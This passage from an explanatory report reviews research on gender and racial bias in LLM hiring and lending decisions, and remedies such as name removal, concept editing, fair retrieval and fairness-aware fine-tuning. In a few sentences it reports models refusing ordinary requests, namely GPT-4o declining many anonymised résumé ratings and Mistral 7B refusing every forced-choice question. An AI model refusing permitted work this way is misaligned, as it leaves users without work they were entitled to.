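Other hiring tests also find that models favour women, but the result depends on what the models are asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 120 résumés from 24 fields. Across all models, women were 14.46% more likely than men with identical résumés to get a yes. But when asked how much to pay the candidate, most models offered women less. The largest gap within one field was 11 cents on the dollar, though across all fields it was under 3 cents.

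Gerszberg and colleagues tried two remedies, asking the models for a reason and appealing to the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither worked consistently. GPT-3.5's hiring decisions showed no statistically significant difference between candidates with different pronouns under the plain prompt, but the difference became highly significant when the prompt appealed to company values. Asking for a reason also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

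However, their bias measure is a weak guide to the size of these effects. It is one minus the p-value of a statistical test, so it reflects how confidently one can detect a difference. With thousands of answers, even a trivial gap can score close to the maximum.

The wording of the job advertisement also affects the ratings. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small open models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to equally qualified candidates, each with an explicit race or gender label. When an advertisement stressed equal opportunity, the average rating was 8.45 for Black candidates and 7.16 for White ones. When it used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", the averages were 6.25 and 6.16.

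The exclusionary wording lowered non-White candidates' scores more than White candidates', which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe as a penalty on non-White candidates. But White candidates still had the lowest average of the four groups tested, so the wording mostly removed the other groups' advantage. The order reversed when the models played job seekers and rated their interest in the exclusionary advertisements, with ratings of 6.88 for Black personas and 7.42 for White ones.

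When advertisements used words like "competitive" and "decisive", the models gave women 6.72 and men 6.85, a difference small enough to be chance. When advertisements used words like "supportive", women scored 7.53 and men 7.11. The job titles changed along with the wording, but the wording still affected women's scores when the models were given only the description.

Bias can also depend on the combination of race and gender. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an audit of more than 360,000 randomised résumés, in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. An average over all Black applicants could hide both effects.

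A common explanation for the preference for women and Black applicants is that developers overcorrect when they train models to avoid traditional discrimination. That is plausible, but these hiring experiments didn't compare models before and after such training. The lender can't assume that its assistant will have the same biases as past loan officers, or that its bias will stay the same when the prompt changes. Favouring one group in advance to correct for bias could make the treatment less equal.

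### Ignoring a name and removing it

An instruction to ignore a name leaves the name in the input, where it can still affect every later step of the computation. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared this instruction with deleting the name. They converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated the candidates in Japanese for two roles each.

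Women scored 0.162 points higher than men on a 10-point scale. Telling the model to disregard the name and not to infer gender from it reduced the gap by about 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. Removing the name reduced the gap by 0.135 points, almost to zero.

It is unsurprising that removing the name worked, because the male and female versions of each prompt were then identical and any remaining difference was noise. This also makes the method attractive, since it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. However, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder. A lender might avoid these refusals by using an ordinary reference number instead, but it would need to test this.

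An instruction can also do harm that a comparison between groups doesn't reveal. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared each decision with the one the same model made when the scenario didn't mention race or gender at all. They adapted 65 scenarios from the 2023 research and tested GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The instructions partly reduced the differences between groups, but moved the answers further from the blinded ones:

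| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The numbers are average distances from the blinded answer, in log-odds. The groups can become more equal while the answers get worse. Suppose the assistant would give an anonymous applicant log-odds of −1, a 27% chance of approval. When the same file has a name, Emily gets 38% and Aisha 62%. After an instruction not to discriminate, both get 95%. The counterfactual gap has closed, but the assistant now approves nearly everyone with that file.

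Christian and Mazor then let the models send a question to a fresh copy of themselves, without the details they were supposed to ignore. The models rarely did this unprompted, and Qwen often left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender. When Christian and Mazor supplied the answer from a correctly blinded copy, both models mostly adopted it, and the differences between groups were no longer significant.

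The lender can get most of this benefit more simply by using ordinary software to remove the name, title and pronouns from each application before the assistant sees it. The lender can keep those details in a separate file for the identity checks. As the college experiment shows, other clues to the applicant's background will remain. These may include an employer, a postcode or a regular payment to a religious charity, and the lender can't delete all of them without also deleting information it needs.

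### A race signal behind equal decisions

If the lender can't remove every clue from the input, it might remove the model's internal representation of what the clues suggest. There is evidence that such a representation can exist even in a model whose decisions look fair. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or White. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names.

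They then averaged the difference between the model's internal representations of the two versions and used this average as a steering vector. They took 32 applications with White names that the model had approved and pushed their representations in the "Black" direction at the middle layers. At the highest strength, nearly all the approvals became denials. Pushing rejected applications in either direction produced hardly any approvals, and pushing approved applications with Black names towards "White" produced few denials. In Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, steering had the most effect on applications with Black names.

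The edits were up to 40 times the average difference between the two names, so they don't show that race affected the model's ordinary decisions. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann built vectors from pairs of same-race names, and these changed far fewer decisions. But those vectors were much shorter, so the same multiplier made a smaller edit. The experiment does show that a signal correlated with race was present and that the later layers could respond to it. This might help explain why a new prompt can reveal a bias that an earlier test missed.

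### From word vectors to affine editing

The idea of subtracting a bias from a vector is older than today's chatbots. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a popular set of word vectors encoded the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". Their remedy was to find a direction $u$ of length 1 that represented gender, and remove each neutral word's component along it:

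$$w' = w - \langle w, u\rangle u$$

Here $\langle w, u\rangle$ is the dot product, which measures how far $w$ extends in the direction $u$. After the change, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he" along that direction.

Removing one direction hid the bias from the test used to define it, but Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg objected in 2019 that much of the bias could still be recovered. "Nurse" remained close to other stereotypically female words, such as "receptionist", so a program could still infer the word's original stereotype from its neighbours.

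Later methods set a stricter target, that no linear classifier should be able to recover the attribute. According to Karvonen and Marks, a method named LEACE showed that this is achievable by making the average representation of each group identical. A short calculation shows why the averages matter. Let $z$ be 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other, let $p$ be the first group's share, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the two groups' average representations. Then

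$$\text{Cov}(h, z) = p(1-p)(r_+ - r_-)$$

A least-squares linear prediction of $z$ from the representation $h$ depends on their covariance. If the averages are equal, the covariance is zero and the best linear prediction is $p$ for everybody.

Non-linear methods may still tell the groups apart. Suppose members of one group have the value −2 or 2 and members of the other have −1 or 1, with positive and negative values equally common in each group. Both averages are zero, but squaring the values gives 4 for the first group and 1 for the second, which separates them perfectly. A language model is also non-linear, so its later layers may still be able to use what remains after the linear signal is erased.

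Karvonen and Marks used a related method, affine concept editing, which moves everyone to a midpoint between the groups. At each layer it works like this:

1. Run the model on the simple 2023 scenarios and average its representations for each group, giving $r_+$ and $r_-$.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that coordinates which always vary widely don't dominate. Scale the result to length 1. This is the direction $u$:

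$$u = \frac{\tilde d}{\lVert \tilde d \rVert}, \qquad \tilde d = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

   The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle r_+, u\rangle + \langle r_-, u\rangle\big)$$

4. While the model reads and answers a real request, replace every representation $v$ with

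$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)u$$

Suppose $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, $b = 1$ and Emily's application produces the representation $v = (3, 1)$. Its position along $u$ is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, which is 1.6 above the midpoint. Subtracting 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, 1.28) gives $v' = (2.04, -0.28)$, whose position along $u$ is 1, the midpoint.

Suppose Aisha's application produces (1.8, −0.6), which differs from Emily's only along $u$. Its position along $u$ is 0.6, so the edit adds 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and also gives (2.04, −0.28). The later computation therefore receives the same vector for both applicants. If their files also differ in income, and income lies at right angles to $u$, the edit leaves that difference unchanged.

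Setting the position to zero, as in the word-vector method, would also have made the two alike. But it would have moved Emily's representation by 2.6 instead of 1.6 and left it further from anything the model normally computes. Karvonen and Marks found in early trials that zeroing worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit targeted race and gender together at every token and every layer, and it required no retraining. Because the directions came from the synthetic scenarios, the real résumés tested whether the edit carried over to new material.

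### Did the edit work?

It did for race. The table shows the results with Meta's details, averaged over the four anti-bias prompts, which stayed in place. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, an academic exam.

| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | Change in acceptance rate | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 0.6 | −6.8 | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.48 |
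| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | +3.6 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | +13.5 | −3.71 |

Across their other tests, Karvonen and Marks report average gaps typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. The edit also worked on the college résumés, although its directions came from scenarios with no mention of these colleges. Mistral's gap fell from 7.6 points to 1.0. Gemma-3 12B's went from 7.6 points in favour of the historically Black colleges to 2.1 in favour of the others. This supports the view that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige.

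The averages make the remaining gaps look smaller than they were, because a gap in favour of men under one prompt cancels a gap in favour of women under another. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one prompt after the edit and men by 3.2 under another. Its average gender gap, ignoring direction, was 2.6 points before the edit and 2.3 after, so the edit barely helped. Some of these differences are probably chance, but the lender will use one prompt, so the result for that prompt is what matters. By the same measure, the edit reduced racial gaps much more, from 10.3 points to 1.6 for Gemma-3 12B and from 11.6 to 1.9 for Mistral.

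More seriously, the edit changed how strict some models were. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance with realistic prompts mainly to correcting bias. That can't explain why Gemma-3 12B accepted more White and Black applicants alike. It accepted 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants before the edit, and 67% of both afterward. With General Motors' details and the instruction to take only the top 10%, the edit raised its overall acceptance rate from 59% to 74%.

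Nobody knows which of these applicants deserved an interview, so it's impossible to say whether the new decisions were better or worse. But a lender whose approval rate jumped by 13 points would want to know why, even if the model now treated groups equally. Gemma-3 12B also lost the most on MMLU, which suggests that the edit disturbed more than its representation of race and gender. Gemma-2 and Mistral each lost less than half a point.

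### What editing requires

Karvonen and Marks showed the bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but tested editing only on open models because it requires access to a model's internal representations. Removing names from the application works with any of these models.

Someone also has to choose the attributes in advance and collect examples of each group. Karvonen and Marks covered only race (Black and White) and gender (male and female). Their edit had no direction for age, disability or religion, and a lender that did not test for bias on one of these would have no reason to add it. The model may also treat Black women differently from what the separate effects of race and gender would predict, so the lender should test combinations too.

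The method relies on a single direction capturing most of the difference between two groups, both in the lender's prompts and in the examples that produced it. That held well for race in these tests, but it doesn't always. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt in which erasing race from two smaller models removed only about half of the bias and transferred poorly to new prompt templates. Tripathy and Buckmann looked for individual features inside Gemma-3 12B that corresponded to race and found none, although steering with the average difference changed decisions. If the information is spread over many features, an auditor can't confirm that a single race feature is off. The lender has to rerun the paired applications after every change of model or prompt.

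Sometimes the lender wants the assistant to use the attribute. If the lender offers a loan scheme for women-owned businesses, an assistant with gender edited out at every token may misjudge who is eligible. The lender would have to switch the edit off for that question or leave the eligibility check to ordinary software.

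## Does retrieval make outputs more or less fair?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds text that nobody at the lender chose for the particular applicant, and that text can change how the assistant treats different groups. Studies disagree about whether it makes outputs more or less fair. *No Free Lunch* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) found that retrieval made models less fair, even when the documents had been screened for bias. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar and Cheng, 2026) found that it usually made them fairer. Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies used different documents and measured bias differently.

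### Screened documents that still did harm

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small Llama models on three datasets. They turned 80% of each dataset into the document collection and tested the models on the rest. One dataset, BBQ, contains questions that invite a stereotyped answer. Some come with enough information to answer, and for the others the correct answer is "unknown". Hu and colleagues made fair documents from answerable questions with their correct answers, and unfair documents from unanswerable questions with stereotyped answers.

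A collection with 20% unfair documents was enough to make the models give biased answers. Screening documents for one kind of bias did not always prevent that bias in the answers. GPT-4o became less fair on race when the documents were free of racial bias but biased about nationality, sexual orientation or gender identity. Even with no unfair documents, fairness fell in most categories. Hu and colleagues found that the retrieved passages led models to say "I do not know" less often and to give definite answers instead, which were sometimes stereotyped.

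The choice of documents may have encouraged this. Every fair BBQ document showed a question with a definite answer, so the passages worked rather like few-shot examples in which "unknown" was never correct. A page of lending policy wouldn't discourage "unknown" answers so directly.

The bias score for unanswerable questions also depends on caution:

$$(1-\text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{\text{stereotyped answers}}{\text{answers other than "unknown"}} - 1\right)$$

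Suppose 60% of the definite answers are stereotyped both before and after retrieval, but accuracy falls from 90% to 70% because the model outputs "unknown" less often. The bias score triples, from 0.02 to 0.06. Stereotyped answers rise from 6% to 18% of the total, which is a real harm, but this happens because the model gives more definite answers, not because a larger share of them is stereotyped.

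Another dataset is closer to lending. The models predicted whether American students had high or low reading scores, and the retrieved documents were other students' records, much as a lender might retrieve similar past applications. All four models treated boys and girls less equally with unaltered records than with none. But if the girls in those records scored higher on average, even accurate predictions would fail a parity test, as an exact income rule can. A lender that retrieves past decisions would face the same conflict between accuracy and parity.

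### General documents and forced choices

Parihar and Cheng didn't build their documents from the tests. They used Wikipedia articles and a sample of web pages, and their main model was Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. Each test sentence had a blank and two possible words, such as "men" and "women". The system retrieved five passages for the sentence, and Parihar and Cheng scored the model's preference as

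$$\max\{0,\; \log P(\text{stereotyped word}) - \log P(\text{other word})\}$$

The overall bias score fell from 2.72 without retrieval to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with web pages. For a single sentence, a fall from 2.72 to 2.33 would take the stereotyped word from about 15 times as likely as the other word to about 10 times. Bias fell in nine of the ten categories but rose for socioeconomic status, which a lender would watch closely. The score for that category rose from 2.07 without retrieval to 2.58 with Wikipedia and 2.48 with web pages.

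These results come from single runs on small, older models, and they didn't fully carry over from one model to the other. On the same sentences, Mistral 7B's score rose from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and 1.56 with web pages, although its bias mostly decreased on two tests of free writing.

The sentence test also has no "I do not know" option, so it can't detect the loss of caution that Hu and colleagues found. Retrieval could weaken a model's preference for the stereotyped word while making the model more willing to choose. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked models to choose between a man and a woman who both fitted an occupation. Without retrieval, Mistral 7B refused every question, so its bias score was zero. With one retrieved passage, it refused only 0.9% of the questions and chose the man in about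 89%. Zhao and colleagues don't treat the refusals as evidence of fairness, because a system that refuses everything isn't useful.

A third measure of bias, agreement with stereotypes, gives different results again. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, asked seven models whether they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped statements. Llama 3 8B agreed with 5.9% of the statements without retrieval, 15.2% with web passages chosen by keyword search, and 25.0% with web passages chosen by an embedding model. The same model became less biased in Parihar and Cheng's test, which drew partly on the same set of sentences. GPT-4o mini's agreement fell from 29.8% to about 23% with retrieval, although Hu and colleagues had found that retrieval made it less fair.

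Zhang and colleagues conclude that retrieval tends to harm small models and help large ones, perhaps because large models are better at recognising biased passages. However, they only asked about stereotyped statements, so the test can't show whether a model became more prejudiced or just more likely to agree with any statement. This matters most for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, whose agreement rose from 2.3% to 57.1%. The lender can't infer much about its own assistant from these averages, so it should repeat its paired-application test with retrieval switched on.

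### Reasoning on top of retrieval

Parihar and Cheng also asked Llama 3 8B to reason step by step before choosing a word. Without retrieval, this barely changed the bias score, from 2.72 to 2.77. With both reasoning and retrieval, the score rose to 3.41 for Wikipedia and 3.53 for web pages. They suggest that written reasoning gives the model explicit justifications for a stereotype.

The score itself may be partly responsible, because it sets every preference for the non-stereotyped word to zero. If the differences in log-probability for two sentences are +2 and −2, the average score is 1. If reasoning about the passages makes the model surer of both choices and doubles the differences, the average score also doubles, although the model still prefers the stereotyped word in one of the two sentences. Counting how often the model preferred the stereotyped word would help to separate the two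 explanations.

Retrieval and reasoning together had an effect that testing each alone would have missed. Many assistants now use both, so the lender should test the complete system.

### How bias passes from passage to answer

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, offer a simple account of how the parts combine. They asked models for one name in reply to questions such as who is a famous athlete, and supplied the single passage that the search ranked highest. They scored each part of the system from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women) and modelled the result as

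$$R = s\,E + L + \varepsilon$$

Here $R$ is the bias of the final answers, $E$ is the bias of the retrieved passages, and $L$ is the bias of the model's answers without retrieval. The sensitivity $s$ measures how closely the answers follow the passages, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else, such as the effect of a poor passage.

For Llama 3.1 8B, $L$ was −0.52, $E$ was −0.25 and $R$ was −0.62. If every answer named one man or one woman, an $R$ of −0.62 would mean that 81% named men. The final answers were more skewed than either the passages or the model alone because both were biased toward men.

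Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the embedding model to favour passages about women, to varying degrees, and found that $R$ rose in a straight line with $E$. It reached zero when $E$ was +0.38. Assuming that the original system lies on the same line, the two points give

$$s \approx \frac{0 - (-0.62)}{0.38 - (-0.25)} = \frac{0.62}{0.63} \approx 0.98$$

Substituting this into the formula for the original system gives $\varepsilon$ = −0.62 + 0.98 × 0.25 + 0.52 ≈ 0.15. A neutral embedder, with $E$ = 0, would remove the search's contribution but not the model's own bias, so $R$ would be −0.52 + 0.15 = −0.37 and about 69% of the answers would still name men. To cancel that bias as well, about 69% of the passages would have to be about women.

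The formula also helps explain why retrieval can improve results on one bias test and worsen them on another. When Zhao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B political passages from a balanced collection, its lean towards liberal answers shrank from −0.72 to −0.30. When they gave it biographies from a collection dominated by men, its gender bias grew from −0.07 to −0.80.

However, sensitivity to the retrieved passages varies widely by topic and model. All six of Kim and colleagues' main models followed the passages closely on gender, and an embedding model with 109 million parameters could offset the bias of a Llama model with 405 billion. The six models followed the passages less closely on political questions. Another model, Qwen 2 7B, had such a strong bias and such low sensitivity that no embedding model could offset that bias.

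### Is it acceptable to skew a search on purpose?

Kim and colleagues wrote their gender questions to have many correct answers. Simone Biles is a correct answer to a question about a famous athlete, so for such questions, skewing the search toward women loses little accuracy and keeps women from disappearing from the answers. Search quality hardly suffered either. On standard collections, the embedders that balanced the gender answers scored 0.519 to 0.528 for their first result, compared with 0.526 for the original embedder.

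The case for skewing retrieval to offset a model's bias is much weaker when one passage is better than the others. Emily and Aisha both need the page on part-time income, and an embedder that favoured pages associated with one group would sometimes retrieve a worse one. Political questions also pose a problem, because the search has to favour conservative documents to balance a liberal-leaning model. A reader who opens the sources then sees a selection slanted to correct a bias they may not know about.

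Someone also has to choose the target share for each group. Zhao and colleagues aimed for equal shares because they had designed their questions to favour neither group, and they warn that equal shares aren't a general requirement. For example, few of the correct answers to a question about nineteenth-century bankers are women.

The right amount of skew also depends on the model. On a scale where 1 is fully conservative, Mistral 7B needed passages at +0.53 to give balanced political answers, and Gemma 2 27B needed −0.22. A lender that changed its model but kept its skewed embedder could make the bias worse. Skewing seems defensible for choosing example entrepreneurs for a leaflet, if the lender discloses this, but it is not defensible for choosing the rules that decide an application.

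### The order of the passages

Most systems give the model several passages, and their order matters. Zhao and colleagues extended the formula by giving each position $p$ its own weight:

$$R = \sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p E_p + L + \varepsilon$$

Suppose a model gives its first passage a weight of 0.6 and its second a weight of 0.2, its own bias is −0.2 and $\varepsilon$ is zero. If the passage about a woman always comes first and the one about a man second, $R$ is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2. With the order reversed, $R$ is −0.6 + 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.6. The collection and every set of passages are balanced in both cases.

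Real weights differed between models and subjects. Llama 3.1 8B relied most on early passages, while Qwen 2.5 7B weighted political passages fairly evenly but gave more weight to later passages when the subject was gender. The formula predicted political bias well, explaining 90% to 99% of its variation across arrangements that Zhao and colleagues had held back. It explained only 40% for Gemma 2 9B with five passages about men and women, possibly because that model refused many of the questions.

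Zhao and colleagues used the weights to build a reranking method, FARO. It adjusts each passage's relevance score according to the group the passage concerns and the weight of the position it would occupy:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{relevance} - \frac{\mu}{|Q|}\, w_p\, a$$

Here $a$ is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, $|Q|$ is the number of questions, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the correction. FARO tries 81 values of $\mu$ and keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted bias is between −0.1 and 0.1.

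With two passages, FARO moved Llama's gender bias from −0.80 to 0.02. The passages scored 0.89 for relevance, where 1 means the two most relevant of 20 candidates and 0 means the two least relevant. Measured bias met the target in 17 of the 24 combinations of model, subject and number of passages. FARO failed for Gemma on political questions, where it kept the most relevant passages and bias went from −0.145 to −0.155 with two passages. It also needs a group label for every passage, and it balances the average over a set of questions, which does not guarantee that any single answer is balanced.

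### When the question reveals who is asking

Kim and colleagues wrote questions that gave no hint of who was asking, but real applicants write in their own way. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested whether that changes what a search finds. They compared health questions in White Mainstream English with the same questions rewritten to include features of African American Language, and searched 112,165 doctors' replies for the correct one. They scored each search as one divided by the rank of the correct reply, so first place earns 1 and tenth place 0.1.

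All five embedding models and the keyword search did worse on the African American Language versions, by 0.023 to 0.051 on average. The automatic rewriting introduced some odd phrasing, so this probably overstates the effect of dialect. But the gap was larger, at 0.034 to 0.091, between questions that patients had written themselves in the two varieties, though those questions also differed in subject. Translating the questions into White Mainstream English didn't close the gap.

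This kind of unfairness can arise even when the documents contain no stereotypes. Suppose the search finds the right policy passage for 85% of one group's questions and 80% of another's. With the other figures from the earlier retrieval example, accuracy is 81.2% for the first group and 77.6% for the second. Tang and colleagues measured only the search, so their results don't show how much of the gap carries through to the final answers. The lender can reduce the risk by building its searches from fields on the application form, such as "part-time" and "eight months in job", instead of from the applicant's own sentences.

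They also found that questions with a political slant brought back more articles with the same slant. They wrote left- and right-leaning questions about the same news stories and searched a collection with equal numbers of articles from each side. The effect was small, equivalent to swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one among ten results about once in every four to nine questions.

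### Accurate sources with a slant

Balanced sources don't guarantee a neutral answer. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, gave models one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article for each of 1,907 questions about American politics. They split the sources' accounts into individual facts and labelled those whose selection or emphasis could sway a reader. Such facts can be true, so checking an answer against its sources would not catch the slant.

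Llama 2 7B repeated 55% to 60% of the slanted facts from each side, and about 48% of the shared and neutral ones. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but neither suggests that the model filtered out the slant. Four of the five models repeated slanted facts from right-leaning articles 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points more often than those from centrist ones, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for any model. (Lai and colleagues left out the fifth, GPT-4o mini, because it had also written the reference answers.) Larger models did no better, and Qwen 2.5 72B repeated more slanted facts from all three sides than the 7B version did.

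Lai and colleagues then tried two prompts and two kinds of preference training. All four made the answers less slanted mainly by making them less informative. Telling Qwen2 7B to be neutral reduced the slanted share of its facts from 10.0% to 6.7%, but it also reduced coverage of the neutral information from 54% to 43%. One form of preference training reduced the slanted share to 2.4% and coverage to 21%. The slant labels are uncertain because human annotators agreed only moderately about which facts were slanted.

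### Retraining the search and filtering its results

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies on the stereotype statements. For each training question, FairFT measures how likely the language model is to give the fair answer with each retrieved passage, then fine-tunes the embedding model to rank passages higher if they make that answer more likely. FairFilter, which requires no training, prompts the language model to reject passages that could introduce bias, then reconsiders the rejected passages and restores any that are essential to the answer.

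The table shows the percentage of stereotyped statements each model agreed with when an embedding model retrieved web pages. For FairFT, the smallest model supplied the training signal throughout.

| Model | No retrieval | Retrieval | With FairFT | With FairFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3 | 57.1 | 24.2 | 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5 | 39.6 | 37.5 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9 | 25.0 | 22.0 | 4.2 |
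| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8 | 22.6 | 23.3 | 25.6 |

FairFT made the three smallest models fairer, but all of them were still less fair than with no retrieval. FairFilter worked very well for Llama 3 8B, which also kept most of the accuracy it gained from retrieval. It answered 21.0% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 21.4% with retrieval but no filter and 16.1% without retrieval.

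But FairFilter made Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini worse. These two models agreed with the most stereotypes before any retrieval, and FairFilter uses each model to screen its own retrieved documents for bias. A model that agrees with a third of the stereotypes it is given may be a poor choice for this screening. The lender could use a different model as the filter, or have people review its few hundred policy pages once.

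Hu and colleagues found that when every document in the collection was a toxic conversation, having another model summarise the retrieved passages first reduced the toxicity of the answers more than reranking, keyword search or query expansion did. A summary can easily drop abusive language, but the experiments with political articles suggest that it would be less reliable at removing a slant that comes from the choice of facts.

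## Does fine-tuning make a model fairer?

Fine-tuning can make a model treat groups more equally, but only if the training includes that aim. The ordinary objective rewards the loan assistant for reproducing past decisions, including prejudiced ones. To change this, the lender can alter the training examples, add a penalty for unequal treatment, or train on pairs of answers with the fairer one marked as better.

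### Swapping groups in the training data

Suppose underwriters approved 70 of 100 past applicants with names like Emily's and 50 of 100 with names like Aisha's, although their finances were similar. Balancing the data, so that each group supplies the same number of examples, wouldn't help because the groups are already the same size. (It helps when a group is so rare that the model learns little about it.)

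Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of every application with the group swapped and the decision unchanged. The training data then contain 200 applications with names like Emily's, of which 70 + 50 = 120 are approvals, and the same numbers for names like Aisha's. The name no longer predicts the decision, so a model that fits the data will give both women a 60% chance. This closes the counterfactual gap, but 60% is only the average of the two groups' past approval rates. If 70% was the right rate for applicants with these finances, the assistant is now too strict with both groups.

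Automatic swaps can also go wrong. Changing "she" to "he" in an application that mentions maternity leave makes it unrealistic. Swapping names, like removing them, leaves other clues in place. Swapping a dialect means rewriting the text.

### Adding a penalty for unequal treatment

A penalty leaves the examples alone and changes what training tries to minimise. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), a study from Google, tested this on software that flags toxic comments. The aim was to flag harmless comments equally often whichever group they mentioned. The training loss was

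$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D(\hat{Y};\, G \mid Y = 0)$$

The first term is the usual loss for wrong labels. In the second, $D$ measures how much the scores $\hat{Y}$ depend on the group $G$ among comments that are truly harmless ($Y=0$), and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The study based $D$ on the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] + \mathbb{E}[k(t,t')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s,t)]$$

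Here $s$ and $s'$ are the scores of two random harmless comments about one group, $t$ and $t'$ are the scores of two about the other, and $k$ is larger when two scores are closer. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, the terms cancel and the penalty is zero.

Suppose one version of the lender's assistant has a task loss of 0.30 and a gap of 0.10 between groups, and another has a loss of 0.32 and a gap of 0.02. If $D$ is the gap, the two totals are equal at $\lambda = 0.25$, and at any higher value the fairer version has the lower total.

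Because the penalty compares only people who deserved the same outcome, it doesn't force equal approval rates on groups that differ in the share of members who qualify. But it requires a reliable record of which outcome each person deserved, and the lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The training data must also include each applicant's group.

### Which correction worked best?

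The Google study compared the penalty with fairness prompts and with a correction applied after the model has made its prediction. The correction comes from a small second model, whose probabilities multiply those of the first:

$$p_{\text{final}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{correction}}(y \mid x)$$

If the first model gives a comment a 60% chance of being toxic (odds of 1.5) and the second gives 40% (odds of 0.67), the combined odds are 1, or 50%. The second model's training also includes the fairness penalty and a term that keeps the final predictions close to the original ones.

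When prompted to judge each comment, the study's language model, PaLM 2 S, wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned Muslims 1.89 times as often as those that mentioned Christians. Training a classifier on the model's internal representations, without a fairness term, improved accuracy but made the system less fair, raising the ratio to 2.24.

Adding the penalty during training generally gave the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy, followed by the later correction. Fairness prompts had little effect. A prompt acts on one comment at a time, while this kind of fairness depends on error rates across thousands of comments.

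However, the "training" in this comparison only fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to vectors from the language model's last layer, leaving the model itself unchanged. The result supports using a penalty for a yes-or-no decision, but provides little evidence about a model that also writes the reasons. The later correction has a practical advantage because it worked on the plain prompted model, where the training penalty can't be used. It still improved fairness when the study applied it to a larger model, though it reduced accuracy more.

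### Preference training against biased answers

For written answers, the lender can use preference training. One common method, direct preference optimisation, takes a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same input and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

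where $p_0$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If Aisha meets the policy as well as Emily does, the preferred answer might approve her and the rejected one refer her. The formula raises the first answer's probability relative to the second's. But it contains no measure of the gap between groups, so its effect on fairness depends entirely on which pairs the lender includes.

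Making a model fairer to one group can make it less fair to another. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) trained three small models to be fairer about gender and then tested them on other attributes too. On questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, average accuracy rose by 2.8% to 3.7%, but it fell significantly on some attributes that the training hadn't targeted, including sexual orientation in Llama 3.1 8B. A lender that trains a model against gender bias therefore needs separate results for disability, age and every other attribute it cares about.

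### Bias that the usual tests miss

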